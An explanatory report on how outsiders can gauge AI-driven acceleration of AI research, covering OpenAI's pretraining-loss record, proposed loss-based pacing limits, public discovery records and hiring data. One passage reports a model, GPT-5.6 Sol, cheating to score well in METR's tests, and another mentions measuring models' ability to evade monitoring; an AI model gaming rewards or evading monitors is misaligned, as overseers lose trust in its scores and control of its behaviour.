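OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The company had explained this choice when it discussed GPT-4.5, a large model from early 2025. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that private code avoids most of the leakage that undermines public benchmarks. However, because the code is private, nobody outside OpenAI can run the test.

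GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this text and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then changed little for almost three years. Mowshowitz observed in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later stages of training. The loss began to drop with GPT-5.3 and has since gone below 0.8. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

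METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), came two days later. It plots OpenAI's figures for 13 models by release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model, so the steeper line does not depend on a model the public cannot use. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss as much as five years at the old one, when scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

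The break is too large to be a matter of judgment, but the number seven is less certain because, like the acceleration factor at Anthropic, it depends on the baseline. GPT-4 came out within about a year of the first GPT-3.5 models and had a loss 0.08 lower, while o3 came out two years after GPT-4 and was only slightly better. METR's first line averages over both periods.

| Baseline | Fall in loss per year | How many times faster loss fell after February 2026 |
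|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | At least 0.08 | At most 2 |
| METR's line for 2022 to February 2026 | 0.022 | 7 |
| GPT-4 to o3 | About 0.004 | Dozens |

The top row shows that loss had fallen at roughly the 2026 pace once before, when AI contributed almost nothing to the research. However, a single step between two models is a poor baseline, and release dates only loosely indicate when a company trained a model.

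The sevenfold figure also does not show how much capability progress has accelerated, which is what OpenAI's Critical threshold of five times the 2024 pace concerns. Equal falls in loss do not represent equal progress. If *α* is 0.15, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 6 times the effective compute if the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.3, 18 times if it is 0.5, and 66 times if it is 0.6. An outsider who has neither the text nor OpenAI's compute figures has little basis for choosing among these floors.

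Capability scores also did not break from their trend as the loss did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of December 5, which suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. If newer models gain less from writing at length than older ones did, their overall scores could rise steadily while their loss falls sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

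### Other reasons for the loss to fall

The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks human work explains most of the break and criticizes METR for leaving that out. By gw's account, OpenAI had spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the problems also let OpenAI use computing power it previously couldn't put into pretraining. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months.

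AI may well have contributed to the later part of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's training loss, but it is an unlikely cause of the beginning. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, a very large model released more than a year earlier, so the first part of the fall only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached. Models released in February or March also came from research done in 2025 or earlier, when agents did much less. Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for no more hours than its people worked.

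Compute is the easiest of these explanations to test. Raschka asked for the same plot with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI would simply have trained them with more compute, but if they lay well below it, the methods or the data must have improved.

Better data may matter more than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of yearly model designs and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget they tried, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They worked far below the scale of a frontier model, so the ratio may not hold for OpenAI. They judged their models by benchmark scores rather than loss, because a model's loss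 on a fixed text depends on its training data as well as its capability.

This last problem affects OpenAI's record because its test text is all code. Suppose a company raises the share of code in its training data from 20 to 40 percent. Its next model will probably predict code better and may predict history books worse, but a chart of its loss on code would show only the improvement.

Some methods may also work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with made-up numbers, of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. A company could discover such a design in 2024, see little benefit, and then get a big improvement in 2026 when it trains a much larger model. The chart would show a burst of progress in 2026, even though the discovery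 behind it was made in 2024.

The break could also be partly an artefact of measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. A small sample makes each loss less precise. However, every model predicts the same text, so an unusually hard sample would raise all the losses rather than produce a sudden drop in 2026. A small sample does more harm if it is unrepresentative, for instance if most of it comes from a few projects written in one style.

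Mowshowitz also raises the concern that the published losses may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it divides text into tokens. Suppose a file has 300 tokens under the old system and the loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 270. If the new system divides the same file into 270 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token and looks worse. A real improvement between the two models could therefore disappear from the chart, which would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and the break sharper. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem.

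### A limit that companies could agree on

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. On November 30, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case to a wider public. They want companies to agree on limits that change over time, and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As evidence that OpenAI was willing to slow down, they pointed to its pause in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants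 Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

A company can measure loss while a model is still training and predict it beforehand from smaller runs, so it could stop before reaching a limit. OpenAI's existing lagging indicator, by contrast, can be met only after months of fast progress. Loss also does not saturate as benchmarks do, at least until it nears its floor. A METR employee, speaking personally in an X post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, considered loss a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone. Much of the acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently, which a limit on computing power would not capture.

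Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming OpenAI's publication and releasing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's capabilities index:

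| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, that is nine months of progress that a limit on loss would not have prevented. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss still matters, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points without being a reasoning model.

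Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a broader estimate than Kaplan's handful of examples. It covers open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Among those whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time, at 52 percent of the rate of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35 to 75 percent. The result was much the same whether Ivanov calculated perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If it carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

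It might cut it by less, because companies would respond to the cap. Kaplan also objects that if companies may not improve pretraining, they will put their chips and researchers into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and a model can learn to score well by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. A cap on loss alone could therefore slow pretraining but speed up reinforcement learning, which worries people more.

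Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could change the measured loss by reorganising training or reformatting the test. Under a cap, a company wants its loss to look high, and it is easy to make a model worse at something. The company could leave most code out of pretraining, record a high loss on code, and then teach the model to program in a later stage that the rule does not cover.

These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of what matters, but the last measure has all the difficulties of measuring uplift and acceleration that using loss was supposed to avoid. Kaplan also wants evaluators embedded in the companies, whereas, according to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays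 provides for an outside check.

### What an outsider could reproduce

Anyone can repeat METR's fit from the published points in a few minutes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the points, because the test text is secret and at least one of the models is unreleased. Even though GPT-6.2 has been released, the public cannot measure its base model's loss, because customers get the model after reinforcement learning and other training have changed its predictions. Ivanov could measure this kind of loss only because open-weight developers publish their base models.

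OpenAI's loss record is therefore reported only. It still deserves to be taken seriously, because publishing it gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, a drawback the company says it weighed, and because a long record is harder to tailor to one purpose than a single figure. OpenAI sells AI, however, so reporting rapid progress is also good publicity. The public also learned of the break only nine months after it began in February, although OpenAI had been tracking the measure internally since at least 2019.

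Outsiders also cannot use one company's figures to check another's. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.8 at one is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at the other. Kaplan considers the slopes comparable, but they also depend on the text. If every loss on Anthropic's code were twice as large as on OpenAI's, Anthropic's slope would be twice as steep for the same progress. The ratio between a company's new slope and its old one would not change, so it is safer to compare those ratios.

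A shared test text would solve part of this. A third party, such as METR or a government institute, could commission new code, scientific writing and ordinary prose, keep it sealed, and measure every company's base models on it. It would need to do the following:

- Score loss per character, so that companies can divide text into tokens however they like.
- Run old models as well as new ones, because a change of pace is visible only against a baseline.
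- Use each part of the text once or a few times and then replace it, since a company could record the text while its model processes it.
- Use enough text. If the loss on individual tokens typically varies by 1.5 around the average, a sample of 10,000 independent tokens gives an error of about 0.015, which is most of a year's progress at OpenAI's old rate. A million tokens would cut the error to 0.0015.

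The developer would still have to provide the base models, and the third party would need some assurance that the company really uses them. The third party could then check loss, but only with that access. A sealed text stops a company from training on the answers to get a low loss, but a company that wants a high loss under a cap can still weaken its base model on purpose. To catch that, the third party would also have to test the finished model for abilities that its base model's loss does not explain.

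Outsiders would need more records to find out why a loss fell. If they knew how much compute each run used, they could separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods and data. Training small models with last year's recipe and this year's, using the same amount of compute, would separate the two more clearly, though it would miss methods that help only at large scale. Davidson wants companies to publish measurements of this sort because they bear on whether a feedback loop could sustain itself. An investigator would also have to know who came up with the better methods before crediting them to AI.

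## Research output, from a public training contest to open mathematical problems

OpenAI keeps the methods behind its falling loss secret, but AI also helps produce work that people publish in full, such as a faster program, a report of a security flaw or a proof. An outsider can check each item without trusting whoever found it or having access to a company. Many are dated, so a long list can show whether discoveries are speeding up. But few of these public lists cover AI research itself, and one of the fullest comes from a contest.

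### A race to train a small model

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They all use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and training ends when the model's loss on a held-out sample of web text falls to 3.28. Contestants may change almost anything else, from the network's design to the code that runs on the chips. The work resembles pretraining at a large company, but on a far smaller scale. Every record comes with its code, so anyone who can rent the chips can check it.

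By March, 36 contributors to the contest had cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Most of the gain came from ideas that METR rated shallow or moderate, such as switching to a newly released software library, which together made training about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again. One of the deepest was Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights during training, from the third record. Muon was later used to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so the contest can produce methods that matter at full scale.

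Four records credited an AI agent along with a person. Specialist teams had built all four agents for this kind of research. One of them, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human contributions looked similar, and four cases are too few to show a difference. The records don't show how much the human partners directed the agents, how much computing power the agents used or how many attempts failed.

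In July, METR (2026) filled some of these gaps by running six models itself, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. The models started from a record set in March. For comparison, METR interviewed two leading contestants. Their answers implied that a person needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 in wages, for each further 1 percent speed-up, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed.

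Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, as much as one or two typical human contributions. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the better models' ideas, but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

METR summarises such results as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget. For Opus 4.8 the horizon was about $3,300, but that depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a person could gain 1 percent for $1,000, the horizon would fall to $120. If the same gain cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400, which is more than METR spent on the whole run.

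The measure suits thresholds about replacing researchers because it has a natural end point, where agents are better value than people at every budget and there is no horizon left to measure. METR notes that the same result across all AI research would meet many definitions of automated AI research. In July the tested models were far from that end point on this one problem. Anyone can repeat the experiment with newer models if they start from a recent record. When METR started from an older one, it found signs that the models had seen later solutions in their training data.

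### Looking for faster discovery in many fields

Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at discovery more broadly in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They collected dated public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, plotted each one, and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when AI's effects might have become visible. They counted discoveries made with or without AI, so the result does not depend on people disclosing that they used it. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and they expect some mistakes remain.

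| Public record | Earlier pace | Pace in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 |
| Security flaws in OpenSSL, encryption software | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 |
| Security flaws in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by August 4 |
| New combinatorics papers on a large preprint server | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Ben Green's list of 100 open mathematical problems | Just under 2 solved a year | 3 solved or partly solved by mid-August |
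| Rating of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 points a year | No acceleration |

Security showed by far the clearest change, but a count of flaws gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws across all software was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited was only 10 percent higher. Attackers sometimes take years to exploit a flaw, so growth in exploited flaws may still rise to match.

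The evidence in mathematics was weaker. Paper counts measure volume, and lists of famous problems are short. Green's list had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025. If solutions kept arriving at random at that rate, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of three or more in eight months. Three solutions are therefore weak evidence of an acceleration, even though AI contributed to two of them.

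METR tracked seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, and found no clear change in the rate of progress in any of them. By then, contestants had credited AI in five NanoGPT records, which made up a small share of the total progress. The contest had picked up in September 2025 after eight slow months, and METR considers it conceivable that contestants were using AI without saying so.

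Cunningham and Rush had expected a bigger effect on algorithms. They suggest that models may be worse at algorithmic work, that the records may be poorer, or that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws. One company's spending can greatly change the number of flaws found. In November, for example, OpenAI announced an automated system that had found and written fixes for 948 flaws in Linux.

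Secrecy is the explanation that matters most for self-improvement. Cunningham and Rush think it plausible that AI companies are finding more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and keeping them secret. If so, the public record would stay flat no matter how fast research inside the companies became. Observers can therefore confirm that discovery has sped up if the public record rises steeply, but they can't rule out a speedup because the record is flat.

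### A proof from an unreleased model

Mathematical research has sped up greatly since August. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. On October 26, it added a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so they are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their peak. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's model proved every case by constructing a new auxiliary equation. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem whose three-dimensional case mathematicians solved only in 2025.

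OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version in Lean the next day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer check that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. OpenAI put both versions online on October 26, so the public could check the result eight days after the company had it. However, the public can verify only the October 26 date, because the October 18 date comes from OpenAI. By comparison, the public waited almost four months to learn that Anthropic might have crossed its doubling threshold.

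A reader of a Lean proof still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but this is usually much easier than following the argument. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives an example from the October 6 release, a result about the Riemann zeta function, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper presenting the result is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Such a result is very unlikely to be wrong. It also shows that some system inside OpenAI, perhaps with human help, could do this by the day of publication, which is one of the few things the public can learn about an unreleased model without relying on the developer's word.

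### What a proof leaves out

A proof, even one written in Lean, does not show how much computing power was used to produce it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours if they all ran throughout. Leech and colleagues put the average October 6 result at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000.

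The cost per result also leaves out failed attempts. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 results, a success rate of about 9 percent. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, counting failures makes each result almost eleven times as expensive, or about $1,100 to $11,000. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had put the cost of the tokens needed to find ten earlier solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. To work out what a new discovery costs, a reader would also need to know what the company spent on problems it did not solve.

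Failures are easier to count when outsiders choose the problems. In February, OpenAI attempted First Proof, a set of ten problems that leading mathematicians had already solved. The company judged that at least five of its answers were probably correct. Because the list was fixed in advance, everyone could see which problems remained.

The date of a proof is also weak evidence of when a model became able to find it. OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes on September 1 after hearing a rumour about rival work, and had checked its proof in Lean by September 6, according to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Without the rumour, the same model might have produced the proof months later or never. A burst of dated discoveries can therefore result from better models or from a company's decision to work on famous problems for a week.

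Mathematicians have asked for more of the missing information. In late September, an advisory group of nine researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published recommendations for AI companies. *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed some of them, publishing quickly and including information about how the model reached its conclusions, but released the model's reasoning for only 10 of 719 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues add that those ten contain compressed summaries of the attempts, not full records. A month later, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

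### An algorithm from outside the company

Academics who use a released model can describe the human part of the work themselves. On November 23, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. An electricity company might use such an algorithm to connect every town with the least cable. It runs in linear time, so a network with twice as many links takes about twice as many steps. An algorithm from the 1990s also ran in linear time, but it relied on random choices, and researchers had looked for decades for one that didn't.

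Computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the three academics' account in the November 2026 post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify. This is better evidence of AI's share than a developer's announcement, because academics build careers on credit for their ideas and have little reason to give it away, whereas OpenAI sells the model. A sceptic could test the claim by giving the same model the same problem, though the model might now find the answer online.

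Other researchers were soon building on the result. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which appeared the same month, cites it and acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra assisted with some proofs. Two more papers from November give a clearer division of labour:

- For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of an algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard. The human researchers simplified both.
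- For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), the researchers already had a slightly weaker theorem. GPT-6 Astra suggested that the full version was true and proposed an approach, and they then wrote a proof with a substantially different structure.

None of the three statements includes the computing cost or the number of failed attempts, and "assisted" could cover anything from checking a formula to supplying the central idea. Still, they show that AI was contributing original ideas to research outside the companies, through models anyone could use. If a threshold required only that AI make new discoveries in theoretical computer science, the public could confirm that AI had crossed it.

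A linear-time algorithm for finding spanning trees is not enough to show self-improvement, because training a language model does not involve that task. The guarantee describes how the work grows with the size of the input network, and earlier methods were already very close to linear, so the algorithm may not make any existing program faster. METR's records of algorithms mostly track practical performance, such as training time on fixed chips, so a theoretical advance like this would not change them.

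### From mathematics to AI research

The same reasoning ability could plausibly help a model improve AI. The day after the October 6 release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that nobody outside OpenAI could judge this. He argued that the system might be a step toward general intelligence or might only exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to check. Because OpenAI had not described the training, the results alone could not show which was true.

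The November papers weaken the second possibility, because they used general-purpose models that also write code and answer everyday questions. But the papers concern problems with checkable answers. A model working on a proof can try thousands of ideas and have a computer reject the bad ones cheaply. In pretraining research, as METR pointed out in July, the value of an idea may not be clear until a company has spent millions of dollars on a training run. An AI that depends on fast, cheap feedback could therefore transform mathematics but speed up pretraining research much less.

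Feedback is easy to get in some other parts of AI development, including the code that runs on the chips and some later stages of training, and companies report improvements there. According to METR, Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23 percent faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 percent. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with work that made generating text more than 15 percent more efficient. Outsiders cannot rerun either measurement on the companies' systems. They also cannot find out how many similar gains the companies have not reported, and fifty separate gains of 1 percent would together make training about 1.6 times as fast.

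A company gives up little by publishing a theorem, and the publicity may help it sell its models. Publishing a better way to train models would help its competitors. The nine latest items on OpenAI's research page in early November, dated from October 21 to November 6, fit this incentive. Two introduced benchmarks, two presented scientific results, three concerned security or monitoring, one described uses in engineering, and one was a safety document for a new model. None described a training method. Nine items from one company are a small sample, but OpenAI's stated plans are consistent with them. *Our new blog for science*, which is dated November 15, promises discoveries and practical advice on using OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in its September report on research acceleration that it would continue to be transparent about self-improvement while protecting "security and proprietary information".

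Outsiders can trace Muon from a hobbyists' contest to Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 because the Chinese companies that made those models described how they trained them. If OpenAI or Anthropic adopted a method that its own AI had invented, the public would have no comparable way to trace it.

Anthropic also limits the effectiveness of its public model Claude Fable 5 on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building pretraining systems, according to the model's safety document as quoted by METR. At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when this happened, but it later made the restriction explicit. A poor result from Fable 5 in a contest like the NanoGPT speedrun could therefore be due to the restriction, which doesn't apply to the version Anthropic's own researchers use.

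## Hiring, headcount and research spending

A company can't hide large-scale hiring as easily as a new training method, because it advertises the jobs, new employees update their online profiles, and it must publish accounts if it is publicly traded. Google's automation level and Anthropic's replacement route both depend on whether AI could do the work of a company's researchers. If it could, the company should need fewer of them, and an outsider might expect hiring to slow and headcount to fall.

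It is just as reasonable to predict that headcount will rise. If AI lets each researcher get three times as much done, an additional researcher is worth more to the company, so it may hire more. Chan and colleagues, who propose headcount as a measure of automation, expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete. Headcount could stay high or rise as long as AI still depends on people for something, such as setting the overall direction of research.

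### Why better AI can raise or lower headcount

Suppose Larch, the invented company, runs 100 research projects a year. Each takes one researcher a full year, half of it spent coding and half deciding what to test and interpreting the results. A researcher costs $1 million a year, so Larch rejects any project worth less than that. Then AI takes over the coding for $100,000 a project. A project now costs $600,000, so one worth $700,000 becomes worth pursuing.

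If Larch has few such ideas, it still runs about 100 projects and needs only 50 researchers. If it has plenty, it might run 300 projects and need 150. Economists would call AI and researchers substitutes if cheaper AI reduces demand for researchers, and complements if it increases that demand. Here, AI that does half of the work can be either, depending on how many such ideas Larch has.

Headcount is the number of projects multiplied by the human time each one takes, and an outsider who knows only the headcount can't separate the two:

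| What happened at Larch | Researcher-years per project | Projects a year | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| AI does the coding, few new ideas are worth pursuing | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| AI is no help, Larch loses half its funding | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| AI does the coding, many new ideas are worth pursuing | 0.5 | 300 | 150 |
| AI is no help, Larch raises more money | 1 | 150 | 150 |
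| AI does 95% of the work, Larch runs 30 times as many projects | 0.05 | 3,000 | 150 |

Larch could employ 150 researchers whether AI does none of the work, half of it or nearly all of it. Headcount would be a clear sign only if AI did all the work, because Larch would then need no researchers, however many projects it ran. Even then, it might keep its staff for a while to check the AI's work. Keeping a full research staff therefore doesn't rule out that a company has crossed Google's or Anthropic's threshold.

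A shortage of chips makes a fall in headcount more likely. If Larch has enough computing power for only 150 projects, it needs 75 researchers once AI does the coding, no matter how many good ideas it has.

Anthropic's code output gives a hint about how much its research depends on the work people still do. Kwa notes that a strict bottleneck outside coding would limit how much code a company produces. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every line of code requires a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, they could do twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Anthropic's code output per engineer had risen eightfold. Either the company can turn extra code into research without much extra human thought, which weakens the case for hiring, or much of the extra code is worth little.

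### Staff numbers at the three companies

Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's news digest *The first frontier lab files*. Anthropic's headcount doubled about every six months in 2023, when AI contributed little to research, and has doubled every seven or eight months on average since then. Fast-growing companies usually slow down in percentage terms as they get bigger, so the difference is not evidence that AI was replacing people.

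By August, Anthropic's interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour its employees worked, yet the company had grown enormously. This is evidence against the simplest replacement story, in which a company shrinks as agents take over its work, and is what one would expect if agents and employees were complements. But Anthropic's revenue and funding also rose sharply, and a company with that much money might hire thousands of people even if each project needed fewer of them.

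Mentat points out that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue was similar to Anthropic's, roughly 27,000 more than Anthropic has. That gap doesn't show that AI does the work of 27,000 people, because Anthropic spends heavily on chips, and a jump in demand for its models can raise revenue long before it hires more staff.

Total headcount is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it includes people in sales, law and marketing. Chan and colleagues would count only AI researchers, leave out staff who build products on top of existing models, and divide the rest by team and seniority. Outsiders can attempt this with LinkedIn profiles, but OpenAI and Anthropic both give many researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", so outsiders can't tell their job or rank from it.

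Google DeepMind is harder to observe from its parent's accounts. Alphabet reports staff and research spending for a group that also runs a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business, so even a large change at the laboratory could be hidden in the totals. DeepMind's British subsidiary files its own annual accounts, which under UK law must include the average number of employees and the cost of employing them. Auditors check both figures, but the figures cover only part of the laboratory, and a private company has nine months after its financial year ends to file. OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that its listing was expected the following year.

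### Vacancies, seniority and pay

Job advertisements are the fastest of these signals and the only one that anyone can check on the day it appears. An outsider could save a company's careers page every week and count the research jobs, but the count would include replacements for people who leave as well as new positions. For example, a company with 5,000 employees that loses 10 percent of them a year has to fill 500 jobs to stay the same size. One advertisement may also lead to ten hires, or stay online after the company has stopped looking. A company that buys a start-up to get its researchers may never advertise for them.

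The mix of junior and senior posts could reveal more than the total. AI that can do an entry-level researcher's work but can't choose a research direction would replace juniors and make seniors more valuable. If Larch lets go of 40 junior researchers paid $400,000 each and hires 15 senior ones at $1.2 million each, its research headcount falls by 25 but its wage bill rises by $2 million. Someone who tracked only headcount would conclude that researchers were becoming less important to Larch, while someone who tracked only pay would conclude the opposite.

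Both changes could have other causes. A company may stop hiring juniors because a rival's collapse has put experienced people on the market, and pay can rise because several rich companies are bidding for the same few hundred researchers. Chan and colleagues also suggest looking at how much researchers' performance varies, using salaries or individual computing budgets as a rough guide. If AI helps the people who use it well far more than the rest, the gap between the best researchers and the median should widen. However, companies have good reason to keep individual pay private, and a large computing budget may reflect the kind of research someone does rather than how well they do it.

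### More researchers as a rival explanation

Hiring can also speed up research directly. Brinsa reports that one researcher in METR's interviews at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest factor behind the company's faster progress. An outsider who sees headcount and model quality rise together therefore has to work out whether more people produced the faster progress, or whether AI did while also making it worthwhile to hire.

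By the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, a company that doubles its research staff and changes nothing else makes progress about 1.46 times as fast. If it also doubles the chips available for experiments, it makes progress twice as fast, with no contribution from AI.

But Anthropic was also hiring quickly during the earlier period, and a steady rate of hiring may only offset discoveries getting harder. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if hiring itself accelerated. The rough totals for 2023 and 2026 don't show that it did, though they can't show what happened to research teams after October 2025, when the measured break occurred. New staff also take months to become productive, and a few exceptional hires can matter more than a hundred ordinary ones.

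METR was better placed to judge because, according to Lorica, it reviewed internal staffing data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The researcher's remark is one person's impression, and the public would need quarterly research headcounts from before and after the break to test it.

### Computing's share of research spending

Chan and colleagues propose another measure that avoids counting people. The capital share of AI research spending is

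(computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending) × 100,

where the total includes pay, computing and everything else. If agents take over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to the chips that run the agents. Companies already track both amounts for budgets and taxes, so the figure would cost them little to produce.

Several changes that have nothing to do with automation can move it just as much:

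| Larch's research budget | Staff | Computing | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $300m | $600m | $100m | 60% |
| Agents replace a third of the staff | $200m | $650m | $100m | 68% |
| Larch trains a larger model | $300m | $860m | $100m | 68% |
| Chip prices rise by 43% | $300m | $860m | $100m | 68% |
| Agents replace a third of the staff and chip prices fall by 31% | $200m | $450m | $100m | 60% |

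A rise in computing's share of research spending is weak evidence of automation, and the last row shows why a flat share is only weak evidence against it. Breaking computing costs down by use would help, because replacing staff with agents should raise spending on agents, while building a larger model raises spending on training. Even with that breakdown, wasteful use of agents would look like automation.

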